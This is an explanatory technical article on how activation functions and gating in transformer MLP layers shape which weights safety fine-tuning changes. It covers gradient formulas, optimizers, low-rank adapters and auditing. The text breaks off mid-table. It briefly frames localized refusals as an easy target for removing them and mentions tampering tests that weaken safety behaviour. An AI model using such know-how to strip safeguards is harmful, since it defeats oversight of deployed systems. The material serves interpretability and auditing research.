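# How activation functions and gating shape where safety fine-tuning is stored

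## MLP layers, activation functions, gates and safety fine-tuning

Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This first phase is called pretraining. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions, and the part called safety fine-tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests or avoid producing harmful text. Safety fine-tuning usually adjusts the same numerical weights that pretraining set, so it does not create a separate safety module.

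If safety fine-tuning stores a model's refusals in a few identifiable components, an auditor can inspect them, and anyone who wants to remove the refusals has a small target. Refusals spread across thousands of components are harder to inspect and may or may not be harder to remove. Much of a model's capacity sits in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each of these layers contains an activation function, a simple nonlinear function that determines how strongly each hidden unit responds to its input. Model designers have changed this function several times since the first transformers of 2017. It is an open question whether their choice affects which weights safety fine-tuning changes, how widely the changes spread and how easily they can be undone.

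### The residual stream and the plain MLP layer

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, represents each token position by a vector. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call the running sum the residual stream, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. In the usual arrangement a layer makes two additions. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, and its MLP layer then processes each position by itself. If $x$ is the stream entering the layer, then

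$$h = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x' = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h)),$$

where LN is a normalization step that rescales the vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A plain MLP layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix to get a wide hidden layer, applies the activation function $\phi$ to each hidden number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The same computation, written one hidden unit (or neuron) at a time, is

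$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(w_i \cdot z)\, v_i .$$

Here $w_i$ holds the read weights of neuron $i$, $\phi(w_i \cdot z)$ is its activation, and $v_i$ is its value vector, the direction it adds to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used this sum to interpret GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. Graduate students looked for patterns among the 30 tokens that each sampled value vector promoted most. About 37 percent of those tokens fitted a recognizable concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. One value vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

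For a given set of weights, a neuron's value vector is fixed and only its activation varies with the input. The neuron can therefore move the residual stream only along the line of that vector, by an amount that its read weights and activation function determine. Fine-tuning can change the read weights, which alters when the neuron responds, or the value vector, which alters what the response does.

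The activation function can affect safety training directly only through the MLP layers, which are one part of the model. In the GPT-2 design, these layers hold about twice as many weights as the attention blocks. But Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that attention supplied 22 to 40 percent of the components that directly carry a next-token prediction in eleven publicly released models.

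### Activation functions and their values

Without a nonlinearity the two matrices of a plain MLP would collapse into one, and the hidden layer would add nothing. Four functions matter most for language models:

- ReLU: $\max(0, t)$
- squared ReLU: $\max(0, t)^2$
- GELU: $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution
- SiLU, also called Swish: $t\,/\,(1 + e^{-t})$

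ReLU, GELU and SiLU each multiply the input by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out. The factor jumps at zero for ReLU and climbs smoothly for the other two. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explained that ReLU keeps or drops an input according to its sign, whereas GELU weights it by its value. GELU and SiLU also give small negative outputs for slightly negative inputs, where ReLU gives zero, because their factor has not yet fallen to 0.

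| Input | ReLU | Squared ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.954 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

GELU and SiLU give small negative outputs for negative inputs. GELU reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, at an input near −0.75, and SiLU reaches its lowest, about −0.28, at an input near −1.28 (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*). To the left of the minimum, both curves rise back towards zero, so a more strongly negative input produces a weaker output. In a GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained with GELU, nearly two thirds of the inputs to the activation function fell in this region.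 A GELU or SiLU neuron that looks "off" is often subtracting a little of its value vector. The slopes of these curves also scale the gradient that reaches the read weights during training.

The table also shows why activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are exactly or nearly zero on a given token, means different things for different functions. ReLU and squared ReLU return exactly zero for every negative input, so those neurons contribute nothing to that token. GELU and SiLU almost never return exactly zero, so researchers must choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, a neuron with an input of −3 counts as inactive under GELU but active under SiLU. Sparsity figures for two such models are comparable only if the cut-off suits both.

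Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) point out in *Training nGPT* that multiplying the input to squared ReLU by a positive factor doesn't change which neurons are active, but scales their output by the square of that factor, so doubling the input quadruples the activation. A fine-tuning step could therefore strengthen a squared ReLU neuron considerably without making it fire on any additional tokens.

Sparse activity also does not imply localized behaviour. Each token may activate only a few neurons, but if different tokens activate different ones, a behaviour that appears across many prompts still depends on many neurons in total.

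### Gated and bilinear layers

A gated MLP gives every neuron two sets of read weights. One feeds the activation function and serves as the gate; the other is a plain linear reading of the input. The neuron's activation is their product:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\, z) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, z\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(g_i \cdot z)\,(u_i \cdot z)\, v_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are rows of the gate and up matrices, and $v_i$ is a column of the down matrix. The names gate, up and down projection are standard; *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses them for the same three matrices. With SiLU as $\phi$ the layer is a SwiGLU, with GELU a GEGLU, and with ReLU a ReGLU. A bilinear layer drops $\phi$ altogether and multiplies the two linear readings directly.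 It is still nonlinear in its input, because a product of two readings is quadratic.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these designs in a 12-layer encoder-decoder model. The gated versions had 2,048 neurons per layer and the plain ones had 3,072, which kept the number of parameters equal. Each version was scored by its log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The three plain versions scored similarly, at 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.683 for SiLU. The gated versions scored lower, at 1.648 for the bilinear layer, 1.645 for ReGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. Most of the gain came from the second linear projection, and less came from the shape of the activation function. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

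The experiment is relevant to safety research in two ways. First, gating and the activation function are separate design choices, and comparing a plain ReLU model with a SwiGLU model changes both. Second, with the same parameter budget, a gated model has a third fewer neurons, each with 50% more weights, so "five percent of neurons" means fewer but larger neurons than in a plain model.

Gating also allows an activation to be strongly negative. The activation of a plain GELU neuron never falls below −0.17. In a gated neuron, the up projection's output has no lower bound, and the activation takes its sign when the gate is open. For example, if the gate's value before SiLU is 2 and the up projection's output is −3, SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, and the activation is about −5.3.

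| Gate reading | Up reading | Bilinear | ReGLU | GEGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5.86 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −6 | −5.86 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The last two rows show the effect of multiplying the negative tail by a second factor. A slightly negative gate reverses the effect of the up reading. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports clear cases of this in trained models. It also notes that flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The value vector alone therefore does not show whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses the tokens along it.

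This makes such neurons easy to misread. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have gated MLPs, Oskin found that 48 and 47 percent of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations, compared with none in GPT-2. Oskin then amplified single components and checked whether the tokens indicated by their value vectors rose. For the negative components in the two gated models, this prediction held in only 4 and 11 percent of cases. Once the reading included the sign of the activation, it held in 96 and 97 percent of cases across each model's components. An audit that applied methods from GPT-2 without accounting for sign would interpret many gated neurons as having the opposite of their real effect.

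When both readings are large and roughly equal, SwiGLU grows like the square of the input. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, attribute outlier values and unstable low-precision training to this growth. They compare their replacement for SwiGLU with a clipped version that caps the gate and clamps the linear reading. Squared ReLU, which is ReGLU with the same read weights for both readings, grows in the same way.

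### Which models use which

The first transformers used ReLU, and so does OPT, a family of open models from Meta. BERT and the early GPT models moved to GELU. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) still described GELU as the usual choice for large models. In its test, SwiGLU's average benchmark score was very slightly higher than GELU's, 42.95 against 42.79, and the paper recommended SwiGLU for future work.

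The field moved to gated MLP layers. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. OLMo, Mistral and Yi, which Gerstner and Schütze examined, also use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma uses GEGLU.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models are the main exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies squared ReLU for the model's mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning starts from Nemotron 3 Nano's weights and keeps most of its settings, so it very probably uses squared ReLU too. Researchers can therefore study exact zeros in the MLP layers of a current model family. The comparison with SwiGLU families is imperfect because Nemotron also replaces many attention blocks with Mamba layers, which carry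 information between positions in a different way.

### How safety fine-tuning changes a model

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* by Xiao and Zhu (2026) divides alignment training into instruction fine-tuning and training on human feedback. Safety fine-tuning uses both.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts together with the answers it should give, refusals included, and raises the probability of those answers token by token. Training on human feedback starts from judgements about which of several answers is better. In its classic form, developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this damages the model's other abilities or exploits mistakes in the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the original:

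$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi_\theta$ closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

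Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline for both. The drift penalty has not disappeared; it sits inside the two ratios. For a safety pair, the preferred answer might be a refusal or a harmless continuation, and the rejected one a harmful or toxic text.

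Both versions of the penalty compare output probabilities, not weights, so two models can have outputs equally close to the original's after very different internal changes. If safety training turns out to change only a small part of a network, the penalty alone does not explain which part.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change. The developer freezes an original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 trainable numbers, under one percent of the 16.8 million in $W$. Their product can still alter every entry of $W$, and hence every neuron in the layer, but only along 16 directions. The developer also chooses which matrices receive adapters, so the location of the change is partly decided before training begins.

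NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Super teaches safety during supervised fine-tuning, together with reasoning, chat, long documents and agentic tasks. Several rounds of reinforcement learning and distillation from specialized teacher models follow. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the finished model would therefore give the combined changes from all this training. Isolating the changes due to safety training requires a controlled experiment in which only the safety data differ.

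### Three meanings of "stored"

When researchers write that fine-tuning stores a behaviour in some part of a network, they may mean that its weights changed, that its activations changed, or that the behaviour fails when that part stops working. These three meanings can point to different parts of the same network, as a toy example shows.

Suppose pretraining has produced a neuron A that responds to harmful requests, and a later neuron B whose value vector favours refusals but whose read weights ignore A's output. Fine-tuning then changes only B's read weights, so that B fires whenever A does. Three methods of finding where the refusal is stored would now give different answers. Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning would identify only B. Comparing activations would identify B and every later neuron that reads what B adds to the stream, perhaps thousands of them, even though their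 weights are unchanged. Switching off neurons one at a time would identify both A and B, because removing either abolishes the refusal, even though fine-tuning changed neither A's weights nor its activation.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. If fine-tuning changes a neuron's value vector but not its read weights, the neuron may fire as before and have a different effect. If either of two neurons can produce a refusal without the other, removing only one won't prevent the refusal, so a test that removes neurons one at a time will miss both.

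Even within the third meaning, the answer depends on the criterion used to identify components. For a typical prediction of the GELU model that Oskin trained, 53 components carried 90 percent of the net score. Removing 13 changed the answer, and 8 could produce it with every other component at that position set to zero. These counts concern ordinary next-token predictions, not refusals, but which neurons count as "the safety neurons" likewise depends on the criterion. Finding components that can steer a behaviour does not show where training stored it. Geva and colleagues cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost half by turning up ten value vectors, although its developers had given the model no safety fine-tuning.

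Each kind of study measures one of these things. Gradient derivations predict which weights will change, and subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones shows which weights did change. Running both models on the same prompts shows which activations changed. Ablation switches a component off to test whether the behaviour depends on it, and activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another to test what they cause. Tampering tests, which change weights or activations until the safety behaviour weakens, come closest to the third meaning, but a change can defeat a refusal without touching the components that produce it.

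## What the gradients allow under each activation function

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. For each batch of training text, the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight's gradient is exactly zero, that batch contributes nothing to the weight's update, so the gradients determine which weights the batch can change. In an MLP layer, the gradients have a simple form in which the activation function appears directly.

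### One update to a plain MLP layer

Consider a single token position. Let $e$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which is the direction in which a change of output would raise the loss fastest. Write $t_i = w_i \cdot z$ for the input to neuron $i$ and $a_i = \phi(t_i)$ for its activation. The layer's output is the sum of the terms $a_i v_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = a_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (e \cdot v_i)\, \phi'(t_i)\, z ,$$

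where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. The training objective enters only through $e$, so the same formulas hold for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The value-vector and read-weight gradients favour different neurons. All the value vectors in the layer move along the same line, $e$, and how far each one moves depends only on its neuron's activation. If the training example is a refusal, the update makes the output of any strongly active neuron promote refusal slightly more, even if the neuron previously had nothing to do with refusals. The read-weight update depends on the activation function's slope and on $e \cdot v_i$, which measures how much the neuron's existing output matters to the loss. If a neuron's value vector is perpendicular to $e$, its read weights don't change, however active it is.

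The activation function's value therefore governs the value vectors, and its slope governs the read weights. The slopes are:

| Input | ReLU | Squared ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.085 | −0.091 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.083 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.085 | 1.091 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1.012 | 1.088 |

When a ReLU neuron's input is negative, its activation and slope are both zero, so neither its value vector nor its read weights get any gradient from that token. In general, a token can change a neuron's value vector only if the activation is non-zero, and its read weights only if the slope is non-zero. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count non-zero slopes separately from non-zero activations, using the term derivative sparsity for the slopes.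 The two counts agree under ReLU but can differ under other functions.

Under GELU and SiLU, a neuron with a negative input still gets a small gradient, but the effect on its value vector can differ from the effect on its read weights. At GELU's lowest point, near an input of −0.75, the slope is zero, so only the value vector can change. At more negative inputs the slope is negative, so a small step that raises the activation towards zero must make the input more negative. The value vector's gradient is also larger under SiLU than under GELU, by a factor of about 35 at an input of −3.

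Squared ReLU has the same exact zeros as ReLU, but the gradients in *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) imply that it favours strongly active neurons. Under ReLU, a neuron with an input of 3 gets three times the gradient on its value vector that a neuron with an input of 1 gets, and the function's slope is the same at both inputs. Under squared ReLU, the first neuron gets nine times the gradient, and the slope at its input is three times as steep.

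Zero activations are common by the time fine-tuning begins. Zhu and colleagues tracked a 162-million-parameter squared ReLU model through pretraining and found that the share of zero activations rose from about 50 percent to 82 percent. In NVIDIA's pretrained 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, the share averaged 92.7 percent, so about 7 percent of its MLP neurons can receive any gradient on a typical token.

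### Gated and bilinear layers

In a gated MLP, write $p_i = g_i \cdot z$ for the gate reading and $q_i = u_i \cdot z$ for the up reading, so that the activation is $\phi(p_i)\,q_i$. Each neuron now has three gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \phi(p_i)\, q_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (e \cdot v_i)\, \phi(p_i)\, z, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = (e \cdot v_i)\, \phi'(p_i)\, q_i\, z .$$

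The gate's output scales the gradient of the up weights, and the up reading scales the gradient of the gate weights. The next table gives the factors multiplying $e$ or $(e \cdot v_i)\,z$ when the up reading is 2.

| Layer | Gate reading | Value vector | Up weights | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ReGLU | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| GEGLU | 2 | 3.91 | 1.95 | 2.17 |
| SwiGLU | 2 | 3.52 | 1.76 | 2.18 |
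| Bilinear | −2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| ReGLU | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GEGLU | −2 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| SwiGLU | −2 | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.18 |

When a ReLU gate is closed, the neuron's gate, up and down projection weights all receive zero gradient. With a smooth gate, some gradient still reaches each of them. A bilinear neuron has no off state, because a gate pre-activation of −2 produces gradients as large as a pre-activation of 2 does.

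Gating also lets fine-tuning recruit an inactive neuron in a way that a plain ReLU does not. If the gate is open but the up projection happens to be zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the output. Its value vector and gate weights get no gradient, but its up weights do, so a single update can make the neuron contribute.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter gated models with 5,632 neurons in every MLP layer. In the model with ReLU gates, an average of 911 neurons per layer (about 16 percent) were active on a token, while in the model with SiLU gates all of them were. A third model had ReLU gates and an added penalty on the size of its activations, which reduced the average to 29. The three models scored 46.4, 47.1 and 46.2 percent on a set of reasoning benchmarks, so models of nearly equal ability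 can differ almost two-hundredfold in how many neurons one token's update can change. The work aimed to make models faster, and none of the models had safety training.

### The optimizer's effect on spread

Whether the small remainders under GELU and SiLU matter depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In a hypothetical example with arbitrary numbers, a layer has 10 neurons with an activation of 1 and 1,000 with an activation of −0.1 on one token, and only the value vectors change.

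Plain gradient descent subtracts $\eta\, a_i\, e$ from each value vector, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When the model processes the same token again, each neuron multiplies the change in its value vector by its activation a second time. The layer's output therefore changes by

$$-\eta\, e \sum_i a_i^2 .$$

The 10 strongly active neurons contribute $10 \times 1^2 = 10$ to the sum, and the 1,000 weakly active ones contribute $1{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$. So half of the change comes from neurons that an observer might have dismissed as inactive.

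A sign-like optimizer looks only at the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The output then changes by

$$-\eta\, \mathrm{sign}(e) \sum_i |a_i| ,$$

and the two groups contribute 10 and 100. The weakly active neurons now carry 100/110 of the change, or about 91 percent. In a ReLU layer their activations would be zero, and they would carry none of it under either rule. Restoring the original value vectors of the 10 strong neurons would undo the whole change in the ReLU layer, half of it in the smooth layer under plain gradient descent, and 9 percent of it in the smooth layer under the sign-like rule.

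The weak group accounts for a larger share of the effect in the read weights. A GELU neuron with an activation of −0.1 has a slope of about 0.30 if its input is near −0.25, or about −0.13 if its input is near −1.5. A neuron with an activation of 1 has a slope of about 1.11. Under plain gradient descent, the effect on the loss grows with the square of the slope. If all the value vectors are equally aligned with $e$, the weak group accounts for between 57 and 88 percent of the effect, depending on which of the two inputs its neurons have. Under the sign-like rule, its share is between 92 and 96 percent.

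Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) points out that without the averaging, Adam is exactly sign descent. On the first step of a run, each average covers only one gradient, so the 91 percent figure applies, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.

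After that, Adam matches sign descent less closely. When a weight's gradient keeps changing sign between batches, the positive and negative values partly cancel in Adam's average and Adam takes a smaller step, as *DP-AdamBC* (2023) explains. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) found that sign descent came close to Adam when each step used the full dataset, but that with small batches it could do worse than plain gradient descent. More recent network tests in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) are still consistent with treating Adam as a form of sign descent. In a typical fine-tuning run, the weak group's share is probably below 91 percent, by an amount that depends on how consistent the gradients are.

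A direct comparison of optimizers supports this. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. AdamW changed about 9 percent of the model's weights and plain stochastic gradient descent changed about 0.01 percent, with nearly the same average score. They also tested AdamW's two components separately. RMSProp, which divides by the size of recent gradients but has no momentum, changed about 14 percent of the weights, while gradient descent with momentum changed about 0.01 percent. The division therefore spreads the update across more weights, as the sign picture predicts. The models were trained on mathematics rather than refusals, and all of them had smooth gates, so the experiment doesn't show whether AdamW would have changed fewer weights with ReLU.

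Real activations are less lopsided than those in the constructed example, but the weak neurons together still carry a noticeable share of the total. *MoE-Prism* (2025) measured DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, and ranked the neurons in each expert by absolute activation on each token. In the median expert, the top quarter carried 67.9 percent of the summed absolute activation. Under a sign-like rule, each neuron's share of the output change from a first step on the value vectors is proportional to its absolute activation, so the weaker three quarters would contribute about a third. Under plain gradient descent, they would contribute about 7 percent if activations were equal within each group.

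Fine-tuning can change neurons that barely affect a model's answers, because the gradient formulas don't exclude them. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept reasonable accuracy until 95 percent of the neurons in its routed experts were dropped, according to *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026). When neurons were dropped, 5 percent of tokens accounted for 55 percent of the total divergence from the full model, and on some longer problems a few such tokens disrupted the answer.

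### From one token to a training run

The analysis so far covers a single token. A fine-tuning batch contains thousands of tokens, and its update can reach any neuron that is active on at least one of them.

*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) provides an early measurement of how fast this union grows. It defines aggregated sparsity as the share of neurons that have not fired on any of the first $t$ tokens of a text. In OPT-6.7B, a ReLU model, about 97 percent of neurons did not fire on any one token, but only about 50 percent were still unused after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text. The union grows more slowly than it would by chance because neighbouring tokens largely reuse the same neurons. If each token activated a random 3 percent of neurons, the unused share after 150 tokens would be $0.97^{150}$, or about 1 percent.

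That experiment used single passages, and a batch of fine-tuning examples on many subjects would presumably widen the union of active neurons faster. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) took the union across separate sequences in the larger OPT-66B and found that it grew with batch size. The union stayed small even for large batches in the early layers, where fewer than 1 percent of neurons were active per token, but it was much larger in the deeper layers. This suggests that if ReLU confines gradient updates at all, it does so mainly in the early layers.

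Over a full training batch, even an extremely sparse model uses most of its neurons. In the penalized model that Cetin and colleagues trained, a token activated 29 of 5,632 neurons on average, about 0.5 percent. But over a training step of about a million tokens, only a little over 30 percent of neurons stayed silent. The rest fired at least once and so received a gradient. While a neuron stays silent, full fine-tuning changes its weights only through the slight shrinking that AdamW applies to all weights. How many neurons stay silent depends on how the model was trained. Partly resetting the gate weights of dead neurons after each step revived almost all of them without lowering benchmark accuracy.

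How far a value vector moves also depends on the optimizer. A value vector that gets a gradient from only one token in a million moves very little under plain gradient descent, but under a strictly sign-like rule it moves as far as one that gets a gradient from every token. Adam falls between the two, since a gradient that depends on one or two tokens per batch is likely to be noisy.

Smooth activation functions leave no such group. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients during reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models, which all have smooth gates. About 99 percent of all parameters received a non-zero gradient at every step, although rounding kept most of the resulting changes from affecting the next forward pass. They had no ReLU model for comparison, and the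 million-token figure above suggests that ReLU and smooth models would differ far less over a batch than on a single token.

Many current models also get exact zeros from expert routing. In a mixture of experts, the experts that the router skips for a token get no gradient from that token, even if they are SwiGLU layers. The set of active experts also grows quickly over consecutive tokens. *BlockFFN* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several routing designs in models with 1.2 billion parameters, all with about 18 percent of experts active per token. Over eight consecutive tokens, the conventional designs used between 39 and 49 percent of experts. The paper's own design, which was trained to use similar experts for neighbouring tokens, used 27 percent. Training can therefore slow this growth, whatever the activation function.

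Models use more experts on longer stretches of text. *Temporal Expert Caching for Accelerating Inference in MoE Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which refines many token positions at once. The model used about 78 of 256 experts per layer when generating 64 tokens, and about 150 when generating 384. At 384 tokens, the ten busiest experts handled about 65 percent of the token assignments. So a fine-tuning run that touches most experts may still put most of its gradient through a few.

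During safety fine-tuning, gradients reach a ReLU neuron or an expert only if some token in the fine-tuning data activates it. A narrow set of harmful requests and short refusals should therefore leave more neurons and experts unchanged than a broad mixture would. Developers who use a broad mixture, as NVIDIA does for Nemotron 3.5 Super, confine the changes much less.

### Low-rank adapters, attention and normalization

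The formulas above assume that every weight can move independently. This does not hold in low-rank adaptation, because neurons share its two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. Usually, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. The effects differ between the two halves of an MLP layer.

Each neuron's read weights have their own row of $B$, which starts at zero. If a ReLU neuron stays silent throughout training, that row gets no gradient and stays at zero, so the neuron's read weights do not change. In the down matrix, each neuron's value vector has its own column of $A$, which is random from the start, and all neurons share $B$. Once the active neurons have moved $B$ away from zero, $BA$ changes every column of the down matrix, including the value vectors of silent neurons, even though their own gradients were exactly zero. These changes have no effect while the neurons are silent, but they will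 affect the model's output on any later text that activates them. Low-rank adaptation of the down matrix thus removes the protection that ReLU gives under full fine-tuning, and comparing that matrix before and after training would not reveal which neurons had been active.

Attention and normalization weights also receive gradients, and changing them changes the input $z$ to every later MLP layer. A normalization layer usually has one learned scale for each coordinate of the residual stream, so changing one scale shifts the inputs of all the neurons that use that coordinate. A ReLU neuron just below zero can therefore switch on without any change to its own weights, after which it also receives gradients.

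How often this happens during safety training is unclear. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the smooth activation functions of Falcon and Llama models with ReLU and trained them on 30 billion more tokens. The overall distribution of inputs to the activation function hardly changed, so the share of silent neurons was predictable in advance. But individual neurons can switch between silent and active even when the overall distribution is stable, and the models were trained on ordinary web text rather than safety data.

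A zero gradient limits which weights can change, but not which activations can. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 to their originals while activations shifted across all the MLP neurons.

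## Experiments that train matched models with different activations or gates

The activation function influences a model's weights throughout pretraining, including what each neuron responds to and how much of the computation the MLP layers do. The gradient formulas don't capture this influence because they take the weights as given. To measure it, researchers train models from scratch that differ in their MLP layers and in as little else as possible. So far, these studies have not examined refusals, so they describe the network that safety fine-tuning starts from but not how fine-tuning changes it.

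### How well read weights predict what activates a neuron

Oskin trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on the same web text and varied the function inside the MLP neurons. The comparison includes GELU, ReLU and two functions that are rare in language models, sigmoid and softplus. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, rises from 0 to 1, and softplus, $\log(1+e^{t})$, is a smoothed ReLU that never reaches zero. For both, a larger input always gives a larger output. This is not true of GELU, or of ReLU, which maps all negative inputs to zero.

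For each neuron, Oskin used the read weights to predict which of 512 candidate tokens would activate it most, then measured which ones did, averaged over many contexts. A score of 0 means the prediction was no better than chance, and 100 means a perfect match. The GELU model scored 58.9 for a neuron's eight strongest tokens and −9.5, worse than chance, for its strongest 256. On the same two tests, softplus scored 80.0 and 82.4, and sigmoid scored 78.0 and 82.4. The softplus and sigmoid scores are about as high as they can be, because two independent measurements of the sigmoid neurons scored only 79 to 82 against each other.

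GELU does badly because its output falls as its input rises toward about −0.75. Suppose one token gives a neuron an input of −1 and another gives it −2. The −1 token ranks higher by the read weights, but GELU turns −1 into −0.159 and −2 into −0.046, so the −2 token produces the higher activation. Most inputs in the GELU models are in this range, so much of the ranking is reversed. The few strongest tokens are unaffected because their inputs are positive.

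Oskin checked this explanation without retraining, by recording the inputs to the neurons of trained GELU models and applying other activation functions to those inputs. With the average input as the predictor, agreement on the top eight tokens was about 67 with GELU and at least 96 with softplus or sigmoid. SiLU also decreases over part of its range, so it probably causes a similar reversal, but Oskin trained no SiLU model. In a GELU model, an auditor who compares read weights before and after safety fine-tuning can therefore trust them only for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

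ReLU scored highest. On a second summary of the same measurement, it scored 76 to 80, compared with 67 to 71 for sigmoid and 34 to 38 for GELU. Each ReLU neuron responded to about 2.5 tokens, compared with five or six for each sigmoid neuron. These differences may partly reflect a weaker model, since the three of eight GELU runs that failed to train properly scored 41 to 49, higher than every successful GELU run. Those scores were still far below ReLU's.

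The models also differed in the median number of components a prediction relied on, where a component is an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head.

| Activation function | Components carrying 90% of a prediction | Components it draws on, traced back through earlier layers | Top-ranked components whose removal changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 736 | 13 |
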